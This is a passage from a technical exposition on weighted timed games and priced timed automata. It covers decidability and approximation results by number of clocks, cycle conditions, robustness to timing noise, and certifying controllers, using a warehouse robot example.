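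If t is ½ or more, a lap never lowers the total, and Max can keep Min going round. If t is far below ½, Max ends the game with a total close to 1. Min does best by waiting just under half a minute. With t = 0.45, Max can end the game with a total of 0.55 or send Min round at −0.1 per lap. After five laps the total is −0.5, and Min can take an exit that adds 1, ending with a total of 0.5. Min therefore guarantees 0.55. To guarantee ½ + ε, Min must be ready for about 1/(4ε) laps and count them. The value is ½, but no strategy for Min guarantees it, and no fixed number of resets is enough to get arbitrarily close.

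The problem stayed open until Monmege, Parreaux and Reynier solved it in a 2022 conference paper by looking at the cycles from Max's side. Their algorithm first splits every location by region and turns strict guards into non-strict ones, which leaves the value unchanged. Max then has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current location and clock reading, and that avoids every cycle Min could benefit from. This lets the algorithm stop following a branch when the play is about to repeat a cyclic path that ends with a reset. If Min can force a negative weight on that path, the algorithm gives the branch the value −∞, so Max will avoid it. Otherwise it gives the branch a value high enough that Min will avoid it.

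One resetting transition can close both a profitable and an unprofitable cycle, so the algorithm must track the whole path, not only its last step. This makes the unfolded game exponentially larger. The running time is exponential in the number of locations and the largest weight, and so doubly exponential in the input size when weights are written in binary.

### Cycles that always cost something

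The other route to an algorithm allows any number of clocks but requires every cycle to change the cost by a minimum amount. The condition applies to region cycles, which return to the same location and region but not necessarily to the same clock readings. *Optimal Reachability in Divergent Weighted Timed Games* (Busatto-Gaston, Monmege and Reynier, 2017) calls a game divergent if every play along a region cycle costs at least 1 or at most −1.

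Suppose first that no weight is negative, so that every region cycle costs at least 1. If Min can guarantee a cost of W, Min has no reason to let a play go through more than W cycles. An algorithm can therefore unfold the game into a tree, with a new node for every visit to a location, and cut each branch after a fixed number of repetitions. The resulting tree is finite, so value iteration stops on it. Two groups of researchers introduced this condition on cycles in 2004 under the name "strictly non-Zeno cost". Zeno's paradoxes concern infinitely many steps that add up to a finite amount, and the condition rules out infinitely many cycles at a finite total cost.

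The definition uses the number 1 because weights and guards use whole numbers. If the costs along the cycles have any positive lower bound, they are therefore at least 1.

With negative weights, the proof uses the strongly connected components of the region graph, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. In a divergent game, all cycles in one component have the same sign. This is easy to show for a game without clocks. If a component had a cycle of total weight 3 and another of total weight −2 through the same node, a play could take the first twice and the second three times. That would make a cycle of total weight 0, which a divergent game cannot have. The proof with clocks needs more care because weights need not be whole numbers, but it leads to the same contradiction.

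The algorithm then processes the components one at a time, starting from the goal. In a component with n nodes and only positive cycles, value iteration stops after at most n rounds. In a component with only negative cycles, Min can push the cost towards −∞ unless Max can force the play out of the component. A reachability check finds the nodes where Max can force this exit, and value iteration started from −∞ computes their values. The procedure takes doubly exponential time, and the value problem is EXPTIME-hard. Checking whether a game is divergent is PSPACE-complete, so a designer can test this condition before starting the larger computation.

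### Allowing free cycles

Many models contain loops of weight zero, such as a controller that switches between two idle modes. Almost divergence allows these loops, but requires that in each component, either every play along a region cycle has weight exactly 0 or at least 1, or every such play has weight exactly 0 or at most −1. The number of clocks matters again under this condition, which the three-clock construction from 2015 already satisfies.

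Guilmant, Ouaknine and colleagues (2025), in *(Un)Decidability of Two-Clock Weighted Timed Games*, illustrate the difficulty with a three-clock game whose value is 1. Min and Max take turns around a cycle, and costs arise only on leaving it. If clock y reads a and Min waits d minutes, Max can end the game at a cost of a + 2d. Min keeps this cost at 1 by waiting half the time left until y = 1. Min can leave at a cost of 1 only when y is exactly 1, so it must eventually wait for all the remaining time, and Max can then end the game at a cost of 2 − a. After n laps of halving the remaining time, this cost is 1 + 1/2ⁿ. Each additional lap lowers it, so value iteration never stops.

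With two clocks this can't happen. Vialard proved it for non-negative weights in a paper for the CSL conference in 2026. The algorithm unfolds the costly cycles into a tree as before. The free cycles remain as small games inside the nodes of the tree, called kernels. After some simplifications, every move inside a kernel resets at least one clock, and all clock readings lie between 0 and 1. One clock then always reads 0, so a single number Δ describes the state:

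- If x = 0, Δ is y.
- If y = 0 and x > 0, Δ is 1 − x.

If x was 0, a wait followed by a reset can only raise Δ, and if y was 0, it can only lower it. A player who can choose the wait freely therefore picks the best point to one side of the current Δ. Each round of value iteration keeps some pieces of the exit-cost functions and replaces others with flat stretches, whose heights come from a fixed finite list. Only finitely many continuous functions have this form, and the functions can only fall from round to round, so the procedure has to stop.

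An early version of Vialard's paper listed the same question for arbitrary weights as open. Angel Wuttke, supervised by Vialard, then extended the proof to that case, and Guilmant and colleagues include the result. The algorithm takes triply exponential time in the input size.

The two-clock undecidability proof has to violate this condition, which it does with ever shorter waits. In the variant of the small machine that returns to state A and never halts, the second round of three steps costs about 0.24 and the third about 0.002. The cost of a round is always positive but has no positive lower bound.

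The known results on computing the exact value fit into one table:

| Clocks | Weights | No condition on cycles | Almost divergent | Divergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | non-negative | computable | computable | computable |
| 1 | arbitrary | computable | computable | computable |
| 2 | non-negative | undecidable | computable | computable |
| 2 | arbitrary | undecidable | computable | computable |
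| 3 or more | non-negative | undecidable | undecidable | computable |
| 3 or more | arbitrary | undecidable | undecidable | computable |

Allowing negative weights changes none of the entries, although it delayed the proofs by years. The problem becomes undecidable at two clocks without a condition and at three under almost divergence. Under divergence, it remains decidable for any number of clocks.

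### Other questions, other thresholds

The threshold also depends on the question being asked. In *Model Checking One-Clock Priced Timed Automata*, Bouyer, Larsen and Markey study systems that have no opponent but more elaborate requirements. Their example is a machine that breaks down repeatedly. Cost accrues at 3 per time unit until a repair begins, and then at 2 or 4 depending on the type of repair. One requirement is that whenever the machine breaks down, it can be repaired at a cost of at most 47. Weighted branching-time logic (WCTL) expresses such requirements as statements about what must happen and what can happen, which can be nested.

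With one clock, checking a WCTL requirement is PSPACE-complete, no harder than checking the same kind of requirement about time alone. The proof divides the clock's range into intervals on which the requirement is either always true or always false. If C is the least common multiple of the positive rates and h is the nesting depth of the cost limits, intervals with endpoints at multiples of 1/Cʰ are fine enough. For example, with rates 2, 3 and 4 and no nesting (h = 1), the endpoints are at multiples of 1/12 of a time unit. With three clocks, the problem is undecidable even though it doesn't involve a game.

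For the linear-time counterpart, which describes single runs, the problem is decidable if the system has one clock and one cost whose rates are all 0 or 1. The paper proves that lifting either restriction makes the problem undecidable.

Lasota, Lehaut and colleagues (2026), in *One-clock synthesis problems*, found an even lower threshold for a type of game without weights. In each round, a player called Timer picks a symbol and a delay, and a player called Monitor answers with a symbol. The play goes on forever, and a nondeterministic timed automaton determines who wins. The automaton accepts a play if at least one of its possible runs on that play succeeds. The problem has eight versions, depending on whose winning plays the automaton describes, which player needs a strategy, and whether that strategy must have finite memory. All eight are undecidable even if the automaton has a single clock.

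Nondeterminism makes that one clock more powerful than the clock in a weighted timed game, because different runs can reset it at different moments. Deterministic specifications are easier. For nondeterministic ones, an earlier result shows that if the automaton describes Timer's winning plays, an algorithm can decide whether Monitor has a controller with at most k clocks, for any k fixed in advance. Limiting the controller's resources can therefore make the problem decidable where limiting the specification does not.

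### Does the robot's budget meet a cycle condition?

For the value problem, a designer has to check the loops in the model. Suppose the robot returns to its dock after each delivery and the next order resets x. Every round then adds at least 9 units to the total, the minimum when traffic is helpful, so the game is divergent. If the robot can guarantee finishing its shift within 200 units, an algorithm has to consider at most 22 deliveries and can compute the value exactly, even with two or more clocks.

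A small modelling choice can remove this property. Suppose the robot's software may check the queue from the dock as often as it likes. The dock uses 5 units a minute, so a check after δ minutes adds 5δ to the total. Because 5δ can be any small positive number, the game is no longer even almost divergent. The designer can repair the model by making each check use a fixed amount of energy, or by requiring a minimum time between checks, which uses one of the clocks.

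Both changes are realistic, since any real check uses some energy and time. But if a check uses a thousandth of a unit, a limit of 25 units allows 25,000 checks on a single branch of the tree. The value is then computable in principle, but computing it is probably impractical.

If the budget counts net energy, deliveries raise the total and recharging lowers it. When the robot can alternate between the two, the same component contains both positive and negative cycles, so the game satisfies neither condition. A budget that counts only energy consumed avoids this problem.

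## Approximate answers, time limits and timing errors

An engineer certifying the warehouse robot usually needs to know its best guaranteed energy use only to within 0.1 units. The approximation problem is to compute, for a given game and error ε > 0, a number that differs from the game's value by at most ε.

The two-clock theorem does not settle whether the value of a game can be approximated, because the gap between the values in its construction can be arbitrarily small. Two positive results also gave some hope that it could be. In 2015 Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey gave an algorithm that approximates the value of almost divergent games with non-negative weights, although no algorithm can compute that value exactly with three clocks. Busatto-Gaston, Monmege and Reynier extended the result to arbitrary weights in 2018.

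### A gap that does not shrink

A proof that rules out approximation needs games whose possible values lie a fixed distance apart. In *Inaproximability in Weighted Timed Games*, Guilmant and Ouaknine (2024) constructed such games with positive and negative weights, starting from probabilistic automata instead of counter machines.

A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states and reads a word made of the letters a and b. Each letter redistributes the probability among the states in fixed proportions. The probability that the automaton accepts a word is the total probability on its accepting states after the last letter. An algorithm based on work by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton can turn any program into an automaton that accepts some word with probability at least 1/2 if the program halts, and accepts no word with probability above 1/10 if the program runs forever.

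In the game, Min picks the word one letter at a time. One group of clocks holds the current probabilities, and after each letter Min sets a second group to the new probabilities it claims. Max penalizes Min for every discrepancy. The game then copies the claimed probabilities into the first group, and the next round begins. Min may go to the goal once the clock for the accepting states reads at least 1/2.

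Suppose all the probability is in state 1, and the letter a sends half of it to state 2 and half to one other state. The correct new reading for state 2 is then 0.5. If Min claims 0.6, Max imposes a penalty of |2 · 0.6 − 1| = 0.2, which is twice the error. In general, the penalty is M times the error, where 1/M is the probability of each single transition.

As in the two-clock proof, Max gets the size of an error by choosing between two routes, but these routes do not end the game. They are built from two kinds of module, which add or subtract r times the reading of a clock x:

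- To add, the game waits for free until x = 2, resets x, and then waits at rate r until two minutes have passed since the module began. If x started at 0.3, the second wait lasts 0.3 minutes and costs 0.3r.
- To subtract, the game charges r per minute during the first wait instead, which costs 1.7r, and then takes a transition of weight −2r. The total changes by −0.3r.

The other clocks reset whenever they reach 2, so after two minutes they all return to their earlier values. The transition of weight −2r is the only one in the game with negative weight. It cancels the fixed part of the round's weight, so an honest round has total weight zero and Max can check Min after every letter.

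If the program halts, Min spells out a suitable word honestly and reaches the goal at a cost of 0. If it does not, the true probability of acceptance never exceeds 1/10, and Min has to make up a difference of at least 0.4 with false claims. Reading further letters cannot magnify the total error in the stored probabilities, so Min's claims must be wrong by at least 0.4 in total, and Max collects at least 0.4M. An algorithm that approximated the value to within 0.1M would therefore solve the halting problem. Allowing a larger error does not help, because multiplying every weight by 1,000 also multiplies the gap between the two cases by 1,000.

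For an automaton with ℓ states, the game has 2ℓ + 3 clocks, so the proof does not show the smallest number of clocks that makes approximation impossible. The construction also needs a lot of time, since every addition or subtraction takes two minutes. Guilmant and Ouaknine conjectured that under a time limit the value problem would remain undecidable but the approximation problem would become solvable. The two-clock theorem confirmed the first part, and Vialard and Ouaknine have since proved the second.

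### Why a time limit helps

A game is time-bounded if, for some number T, every play that starts with all clocks at 0 lasts at most T minutes. For such games, the approximation algorithm by Vialard and Ouaknine works with any number of clocks and with weights of either sign. An algorithm can check in exponential time whether a game is time-bounded.

To meet this condition for an eight-hour warehouse shift, the designer can add a clock z that never resets and put the guard z ≤ 480 on every transition. The theorem then applies to both of the earlier models that fail the cycle conditions, the one in which the robot can check the queue any number of times and the one in which it alternates between deliveries and recharging.

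Without a time limit, value iteration can converge to the wrong value. In an example from the paper, Max can end the game with a total of −1, or wait for ε minutes and hand over to Min. Min can then go round a loop any number of times, changing the total by −ε each time, and leave for free. Min could therefore push the total towards −∞, so Max should accept −1, which is the value of the game. But each round of value iteration allows Min only a fixed number of moves. With 101 moves, Min can complete 50 loops, so if Max chooses ε = 0.001, the total falls only to −0.05. Max can bring it as close to 0 as he likes by choosing a smaller ε, so every round of value iteration gives 0 instead of −1.

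The procedure fails because a tiny change in a clock reading changes the value enormously. Under a time limit this cannot happen between two readings in the same region. If no clock differs by more than h between them, the values differ by at most

2 · T · w_max · d · h,

where d is the number of clocks and w_max is the largest difference between two cost rates, counting 0 as a rate.

The proof compares two plays that start from the two readings and take the same transitions. Because the readings lie in the same region, any transition possible in one play is possible in the other after a slightly different wait. The players can always choose waits that bring the largest clock's values in the two plays closer together. Once these values agree, the waits can be identical until that clock resets and another becomes the largest. In each phase during which one clock stays the largest, the waits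 differ by at most 2h in total. Each of the d clocks can become the largest at most T times, so there are at most d · T phases, and each minute of difference changes the total weight by at most w_max.

In the original warehouse game, T = 2, d = 2 and w_max = 10, so the limit on the slope is 80 units per minute. The steepest function that value iteration found there, 21 − 10x on the ramp, changes by only 10 units per minute.

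### How many rounds are enough

Proving that k rounds of value iteration suffice for an error of ε requires showing that Min can finish within k moves and that this limit worsens Min's result by at most ε.

The algorithm first splits the locations by region and moves the fixed costs of transitions to the exits of the game. In a time-bounded game, at most one minute can then pass inside any strongly connected component. Suppose the location with the lowest rate in such a component belongs to Min. If Min waits there, goes round a cycle and waits there again, all within a short time h, Min can instead wait there once for the same total time. No other location in the component has a lower rate, so this costs no more.

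The replacement skips the resets on the cycle, so some clock readings are now wrong by up to 2h. If s = 2 · T · w_max · d is the limit on the slope, these errors worsen Min's later result by at most 2h · s. Setting h = η/(2s) keeps this loss within an allowance η. Any d + 1 remaining visits with a positive wait then take at least h minutes in total. Since only one minute is available, there can be at most d · (⌊2s/η⌋ + 1) such visits. If the cheapest location belongs to Max, the proof shows that Max loses at most η by never waiting there for a positive time shorter than h.

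The proof then treats the next cheapest location in the same way, within each stretch of play between two such visits. It has to divide the allowance among all these stretches. A smaller allowance permits more visits, which means that the next allowance is smaller still. If n is the number of locations after preprocessing, this leads to a limit of

((2 · d · s + d + 1)/ε)^(2ⁿ − 1) · n^(2ⁿ⁺¹)

rounds, for two or more clocks.

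With two clocks, a time limit of one minute, rates that differ by at most 1, three locations after preprocessing and an error of 0.1, s = 4 and the formula gives 190⁷ · 3¹⁶, or about 4 · 10²³ rounds. At a billion rounds per second, this would take about 12 million years. Three locations is also an optimistic assumption, because according to the paper's formula, preprocessing can turn a single location into 90, even if no transition has a fixed cost.

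Vialard and Ouaknine say their bound is far from tight. It allows a full minute for each stretch of play, although all the stretches share one minute. Even with this corrected, the number of rounds would still be triply exponential in the input size. Round n takes time exponential in n, so the whole algorithm runs in quadruply exponential time. The theorem therefore establishes what is computable, but the algorithm would take too long for anyone to run it to its guaranteed stopping point.

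Value iteration is useful even when stopped early, because every round gives an upper bound on the value. If the result after 50 rounds is below the budget, some controller can meet the budget, and confirming this requires no convergence theorem. Convergence matters for showing that no controller can meet the budget, because a later round might still lower the result.

The exact threshold also matters less if a small error is acceptable. Running the algorithm with smaller and smaller errors eventually shows whether the value is above or below a budget B, unless the two are equal. The two-clock construction relies on this exception. Max can always end that game with at least 64, so its value is exactly 64 if the machine never halts. An engineer who accepts a tolerance of ε can instead approximate the value to within ε/2. If the result is at most B + ε/2, the value is at most B + ε. Otherwise,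 no controller can meet B.

Whether approximation is possible remains open for games with non-negative weights and no time limit, which are a natural fit for energy use. Guilmant and Ouaknine conjecture that it is, because without negative weights they see no way to let Max check Min arbitrarily often. The proof for time-bounded games may help, because if Min can guarantee a total weight of at most 200, Min has no reason to let a play spend more than 200 minutes in locations with a positive rate, although time in locations with rate 0 has no such limit.

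| Restriction | Weights | Exact value | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | non-negative | undecidable from two clocks | open |
| none | arbitrary | undecidable from two clocks | undecidable in general |
| almost divergent | either | undecidable from three clocks | computable |
| time-bounded | either | undecidable from two clocks | computable |

### Letting Max disturb the timing

So far, Min could act at exactly the moment it chose. No real controller can do this, and the undecidability proofs rely heavily on this ability. Even the small machine in the two-clock construction requires a wait of 0.032 minutes, and longer programs need far shorter waits. One might hope that small timing errors would destroy the stored information and make the value computable.

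*Reaching as Cheap as Possible in 1-Clock Robust Weighted Timed Games* (Bertrand, Gautrin and Parreaux, 2026) studies a robust version of the game, in which Max can lengthen each of Min's waits by up to a fixed p > 0. It uses the conservative semantics, in which Min may propose a wait only if the guard holds for every extension Max could choose. As p shrinks, Min has more options and Max has less influence, so the cost that Min can guarantee falls or stays the same. The robust value is the limit of this cost as p tends to 0, and it is never lower than the exact value.

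Under this definition the warehouse robot can't deliver anything. It may enter the hatch only when x = 2, and no wait satisfies that guard after even the slightest delay. The model needs a hatch that stays open for a while, say from x = 2 to x = 3. The robot then does best by aiming to leave its dock at minute 4/3 + 5p/9, and it can guarantee

14⅓ + 65p/9.

As p tends to 0, this tends to 14⅓, so the robust and exact values agree for the repaired model. The size of p still matters for a given controller. With p = 0.01 minutes (0.6 seconds), the best guaranteed cost is about 14.41, so a budget of 14.4 cannot be guaranteed.

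In other games the two values differ even in the limit. Bertrand and colleagues give an example with one clock, x. Max starts in a location where waiting lowers the total by 1 per minute, and must hand over to Min by x = 1. Min then has two exits to the goal. The first adds 1 to the total and is available while x ≤ 1, and the second adds 3 and is available while x ≤ 2. Waiting in Min's location adds nothing. With exact timing, Min takes the first exit whenever Max hands over. Max would only lower the total by waiting, so Max hands over at once and the value is 1.

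With noise, Max waits until x is just above 1 − p. Min can then no longer use the lower-weight exit, because the noise could push x past 1. The total is almost −(1 − p) + 3 = 2 + p, and the robust value is 2. Waiting lowers the total by nearly 1, but the exit Min must use adds 2 more than the other one.

The second example has no alternative exit. Max again has to hand over by x = 1 and loses by waiting. In Min's location, waiting lowers the total by 1 per minute, and the only way to the goal adds nothing to the total but requires x ≤ 1. With exact timing, Max hands over at once, Min waits for a full minute, and the value is −1. With noise, Max hands over when x is just above 1 − p. Min then never reaches the goal, so the robust value is +∞ for every positive p.

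A designer can find out whether a model has such a fatal weakness. In *Synthesis of Robust Optimal Real-Time Systems*, Monmege, Parreaux and Reynier (2024) prove that, for models with any number of clocks, an algorithm can decide whether Min can force the play to the goal for some positive p. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, as it is without noise.

### Noise does not remove the undecidability

With one clock, an algorithm can also decide whether the robust value is at most a given threshold. Bertrand and colleagues prove this for positive and negative weights, provided that the clock has an upper limit and no configuration has an exact value of −∞. They translate the game into another one-clock game whose exact value equals the robust value of the original, then apply the known one-clock algorithm.

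Noise can block a path that works with exact timing only when Min's own earlier transition requires the clock to reach the upper limit of a later guard, or when Max can push the clock up to that limit, as in both examples. Deleting the blocked transitions would be wrong, because Max may get a higher total by not blocking them. Suppose that in the first example waiting changes the total by −3 per minute and the second exit adds 2. Blocking the other exit would then leave Max with a total of about −1, so Max prefers to hand over at once and get 1.

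The translated game therefore leaves the choice to Max. It contains one copy of the original game for each whole number up to the clock's limit. At x = 1, for example, Max may jump to copy 1, where Min has no transitions whose guards end at 1. The number of copies can be exponential in the input size, which makes the running time doubly exponential.

For games with more clocks, Monmege and colleagues show that the robust value problem is decidable if the game is divergent or has no cycles, again excluding exact values of −∞ in the divergent case. Their version of value iteration keeps p as an unknown and produces formulas like 14⅓ + 65p/9, with an upper limit on p below which they hold, so an engineer also learns how much timing error the calculation covers.

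The robust problem is undecidable in general. Patricia Bouyer, Nicolas Markey and Ocan Sankur first proved this for ten clocks, and *Revisiting Robustness in Priced Timed Games* (Guha, Krishna and colleagues, 2015) reduced the number to five. Both proofs use the excess semantics, in which a guard only has to hold for the wait Min proposes, even if Max's disturbance then takes the clock outside the guard. Neither proof covers games with two, three or four clocks.

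The five-clock construction shows why vanishing noise leaves the stored information intact. It stores a counter value i as a clock reading of 1/2ⁱ plus any accumulated noise. To add 1, Min must halve the current reading, including the noise, so earlier disturbances do not count as new mistakes. If Max checks a correct wait, the total cost is at most 2 plus twice the latest disturbance, and this bound tends to 2 as the noise vanishes. After a wrong wait, Max can keep the total cost above 2 even in the limit. Min therefore has a strategy with a limiting cost of at most 2 exactly when the program halts.

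In this construction Max owns no locations and can only disturb Min's waits. Under the conservative semantics, the same restriction on Max makes the problem PSPACE-complete, so decidability can depend on whether the guard applies before or after the disturbance. Guha and colleagues report that under the excess semantics the problem is also undecidable for a fixed disturbance of up to a third of a time unit, so knowing the size of the disturbance does not make the problem decidable in general. A disturbed clock can still take infinitely many readings, unlike a clock that advances in fixed ticks.

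## Checking a fixed controller, and comparing it with the best possible one

The undecidability results so far concern games in which Min still has to choose a strategy. A certifier usually receives a finished controller, so only Max has choices left.

### Removing one player

Suppose the finished controller is a timed automaton with finitely many internal states, perhaps some clocks of its own, and rules such as "leave the dock when x = 1". Combining it with the plant gives a larger timed automaton that has the clocks of both. Each of its locations is a pair of a plant location and a controller state. The combination keeps all of Max's moves, but only the Min moves that the controller prescribes. With the plant's weights added, this is a weighted timed automaton with one player, and the controller's worst-case cost is the supremum of the costs of its runs.

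The trained warehouse robot fits this description. Its single neuron outputs max{1.3 − x, 0}, which is the same rule as "wait until x = 1.3". Guards can only use whole numbers, so the certifier measures time in tenths of a minute and energy in tenths of a unit. The robot then leaves at x = 13, the hatch opens at x = 20, and the fixed amounts of energy for the ramp and aisle become 10 and 70. The energy rates stay numerically the same, because 5 units a minute equals 5 tenths of a unit per tenth of a minute. Rescaling works for any controller whose constants are fractions. Many neural networks output waiting times that no timed automaton can reproduce, so checking them requires other methods.

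No real timer is exact, so suppose the robot leaves at some moment between minute 1.2 and minute 1.4. The certifier is looking for the worst case and can treat this imprecision as one more choice for Max. These are the totals for departures at whole tenths of a minute, converted back to ordinary units:

| Departure (minute) | Sent to the ramp | Sent to the level aisle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
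| 1.3 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| 1.4 | 14.0 | 14.6 |

The highest total in the table is 15 units. The robot could leave at infinitely many other moments, but none gives a higher total, so the robot still meets a budget of 15.

### Why whole-number times are enough

The transitions of a run happen at times T₁, T₂ and so on. A clock's reading at a transition is the time since its last reset, so every guard compares the difference between two of these times with a whole number. For a fixed sequence of transitions, the total cost is a linear function of the times.

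We group the transitions by the fractional part of their times and shift one group together, slightly earlier or later. Every guard still holds as long as the shifted times do not pass another group's fractional part or a whole number. The cost changes at a constant rate during the shift, so shifting in at least one direction does not lower it. We shift in that direction until the group merges with another or its times become whole numbers. Repeating this gives a run with only whole-number times that costs at least as much as the original. If some guards are strict, such as x > 0, the run may only be able to come arbitrarily close to those times.

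This argument fails in the game because Min minimises the larger of two linear functions, and the minimum can lie where they cross, as it did at minute 4/3. Once the controller is fixed, Max picks a route and a departure time to maximise a single linear function, which reaches its maximum at an end of the permitted interval.

A finite graph is therefore enough to compute the worst-case cost. Each node records a location, a region and a corner of that region, which is a point with whole-number clock readings that the clocks can reach or approach. The weight of each edge is the cost of moving between two such points. The worst-case cost is the weight of the heaviest path to the goal. If a path can pass through a cycle of positive weight and still reach the goal, the worst case is unbounded. Otherwise, the heaviest path does not need to visit any node twice.

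The graph can be exponentially larger than the automaton, but a search can generate nodes as needed and store only the current one, a step count and the running total. The problem is PSPACE-complete for both lowest and highest costs, with any number of clocks and with weights of either sign. It is PSPACE-hard because deciding whether an automaton can reach its goal at all is already PSPACE-complete.

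The heaviest path covers only runs that reach the goal. An infinite run that never reaches it has weight +∞, so the certifier also has to rule out such runs, along with any in which the controller gets stuck. Neither check involves weights, and the ordinary region graph is enough for both.

This answers question 1, whether a given controller stays within budget, for every controller that is a timed automaton. The same method still works if the robot's software adds a third clock to the plant's two, whereas three clocks make the value problem undecidable even for almost divergent games. More clocks make the calculation harder, though. Deciding whether a one-clock automaton can reach a location is no harder than deciding whether a path exists in a directed graph. With two clocks the problem is already PSPACE-complete, as *Reachability in Two-Clock Timed Automata is PSPACE-complete* (2013) shows,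 so two clocks are a threshold here too, but for complexity rather than decidability.

The same calculation applies to strategies computed for an unweighted game. Suppose an algorithm uses only the delivery deadline and allows the robot to leave its dock at any time in the first two minutes. The cheapest run under this rule costs 9 units and the most expensive costs 21. If the budget is 25, the engineer can keep the rule. If the budget is 15, the engineer must narrow the departure window and can test the new rule in the same way.

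### From corners to a usable tool

Software tools use priced zones because graphs built from regions and corners, though good for proofs, are too fine-grained for software. A zone is a set of clock readings defined by limits on the clocks and on their differences, such as x ≤ 2 and y − x ≤ 1. A priced zone adds a linear formula for the lowest cost of reaching each point in the zone. The search computes priced zones one after another from the initial location, and drops a new one if an earlier one covers the same situations at no greater cost.

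Older versions of this search needed an upper limit on every clock to guarantee that they would stop. In *Symbolic Optimal Reachability in Weighted Timed Automata*, Bouyer, Colange and Markey give a small example in which the search never stops without one. Clock x resets every minute, clock y never resets, and the exit opens once y is at least 10. Each time x resets, the difference between y and x grows, so the search keeps finding new zones. Adding a limit to each clock makes the search stop but can make the number of states exponentially larger. Their comparison of zones instead treats all readings above the largest constant in any guard as equivalent. Once y passes 10, further resets produce only equivalent zones, and the search can stop.

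One use they name is computing best- and worst-case execution times, the shortest and longest times a program can take to finish. A certifier can find the longest time by answering question 1 with a rate of 1 in every location.

### When one energy meter is not enough

A controller may have to respect several limits, such as those on energy and on the motor's running time. If every run must respect every limit, the certifier can compute the worst case for each quantity separately, because a run that violates the requirement exceeds at least one limit.

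Some requirements do not split up like this. Suppose a contract allows the robot to use more than 200 units of energy in a shift only if it spends at least 300 minutes carrying parcels. A run violates the contract if it uses more than 200 units and carries parcels for less than 300 minutes, so the certifier has to search for a run that satisfies both a lower limit on energy and an upper limit on carrying time.

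Deciding whether some run satisfies a set of upper limits is PSPACE-complete for any number of meters that never run backwards. Scoones, Shirmohammadi and Worrell (2024) explain in *Reachability for Multi-Priced Timed Automata with Positive and Negative Rates* that the problem becomes undecidable in general when there are both upper and lower limits. According to *Costs and Rewards in Priced Timed Automata* (2018), it remains undecidable even if each meter either stands still or runs at rate 1.

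With several meters, checking only runs with whole-number times is no longer enough. Let one meter record the heat the robot loses in its dock, at 5 units a minute, and another the minutes it spends queuing. If the upper limits are 7 units of heat and 0.6 minutes of queuing, the robot has to leave at exactly minute 1.4. Leaving at minute 1 gives the readings (5, 1), and leaving at minute 2 gives (10, 0). The readings (7, 0.6) are a weighted average of the two, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. In general, with d meters, every reachable set of readings is a weighted average of d + 1 sets of readings that runs can reach by taking the same transitions at whole-number times.

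The certifier therefore has to solve inequalities in which whole-number unknowns, the readings, are multiplied by real unknowns, the weights of the average. Cycles allow the readings to grow without limit. Scoones and colleagues show that systems of this form can express multiplication of whole numbers. To force z = u · v, for instance, it suffices to require

(u + v)/z = 1/u + 1/v.

When u = 2, v = 3 and z = 6, both sides equal 5/6. Hilbert's tenth problem is to decide whether a set of equations built from additions and multiplications has a solution in whole numbers, and it is undecidable.

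Scoones and colleagues prove that the problem becomes decidable in nondeterministic exponential time if the algorithm is allowed a tolerance ε, even for meters that can run backwards. The algorithm must answer yes if some run meets all the limits with ε to spare, and no if no run meets them at all. In between, either answer is acceptable. When the certifier is searching for violations, a "no" guarantees that none exists with a margin of ε. Question 1 can therefore be undecidable for a complicated requirement on several quantities, but not for a single energy budget.

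### Searching through all controllers

Question 2, whether any controller could stay within budget, is undecidable with two or more clocks, both when Min must achieve the budget and when Min only has to approach it.

Testing one controller at a time gives a partial answer. Only finitely many timed automata have at most ten states, one additional clock, and guard constants that are multiples of a tenth of a minute up to some maximum, if we ignore the names of states and clocks. A program can compute the worst-case cost of each and decide whether any meets the budget. It can then repeat the search with more states, more clocks and finer fractions. If some timed automaton meets the budget, the program will eventually find one, but if none does, the search never ends.

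In the game built from a program that never halts, this search finds an endless series of controllers with worst-case costs ever closer to 64. It can find them because Min's honest strategies wait for clock readings that are fixed fractions, such as 0.9 and 0.96, and are therefore timed automata. The search succeeds with a budget of 64.001 but runs forever with a budget of exactly 64, since no strategy of any kind achieves 64 in that game.

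### The optimality gap is undecidable

Question 3 concerns the optimality gap, cost(σ) − Val. Guilmant and colleagues state their theorem for the value, but the same construction also implies that the gap is undecidable.

Take the game for an arbitrary two-counter machine, and let σ be the controller that leaves at once. Its cost is 65 whatever the machine does and whatever Max does, so its gap is

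65 − Val.

The gap is less than 1 exactly when the value is greater than 64, which happens exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decides whether the gap is less than 1 would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

This controller makes one decision, and its cost is known exactly. The only difficulty is comparing it with controllers that nobody has built. For the small machine that halts after three steps, honest play costs 64.008, so the gap of σ is at least 0.992 but less than 1. Changing one instruction so that the machine runs forever makes the gap exactly 1. We can see whether machines this small halt, but no general method can determine this for all machines.

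The gap is the controller's worst-case cost minus the value, so when the worst-case cost is known, either of the other two quantities can be computed from the other. For controllers that are timed automata, the gap is therefore computable in every class of games whose value is computable, such as one-clock games and divergent games.

### Bounding the gap with a fixed opponent

A certifier can often show that a gap is small without computing the value. Fixing a strategy for Max leaves a one-player game for Min. If Max's strategy is a timed automaton, the certifier can compute the minimum weight of a run against it in polynomial space. This weight is a lower bound on the value, because no controller can achieve a lower weight against that strategy.

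The trained robot, with an exact timer, has a worst-case cost of 14.5. Different rules for the traffic give different bounds on its gap:

| Rule for the traffic | Robot's best departure | Lower bound on the value | Gap is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the level aisle | minute 0 | 9 | 5.5 |
| always the ramp | minute 2 | 11 | 3.5 |
| ramp before minute 1, then the aisle | minute 1 | 13 | 1.5 |
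| ramp before minute 1.3, then the aisle | minute 1.3 | 14.2 | 0.3 |
| ramp before minute 4/3, then the aisle | minute 4/3 | 14⅓ | 1/6 |

A manufacturer who wants to claim that the robot is within 0.3 units of the best possible can publish the controller together with the fourth rule. An inspector then has to solve two one-player problems instead of the game. Finding a good rule for the traffic may be hard, but checking it is the same kind of calculation as checking the controller.

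If the value is finite, Max has strategies that guarantee a cost arbitrarily close to it. But these strategies may depend on the entire history of the play or require waits of unlimited precision, so a timed automaton may not be able to implement any of them.

For time-bounded games, the gap can also be estimated with the approximation algorithm of Vialard and Ouaknine. Subtracting the algorithm's result from the controller's exact cost gives the gap, with no error beyond the algorithm's own. Vialard and Ouaknine argue that a time limit suits real-time systems well, since either the system runs for a limited period or engineers verify only a limited period of its operation. The algorithm's guaranteed running time is far too long for practical use, so a published opponent is more realistic evidence.

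### When a certifier needs the gap

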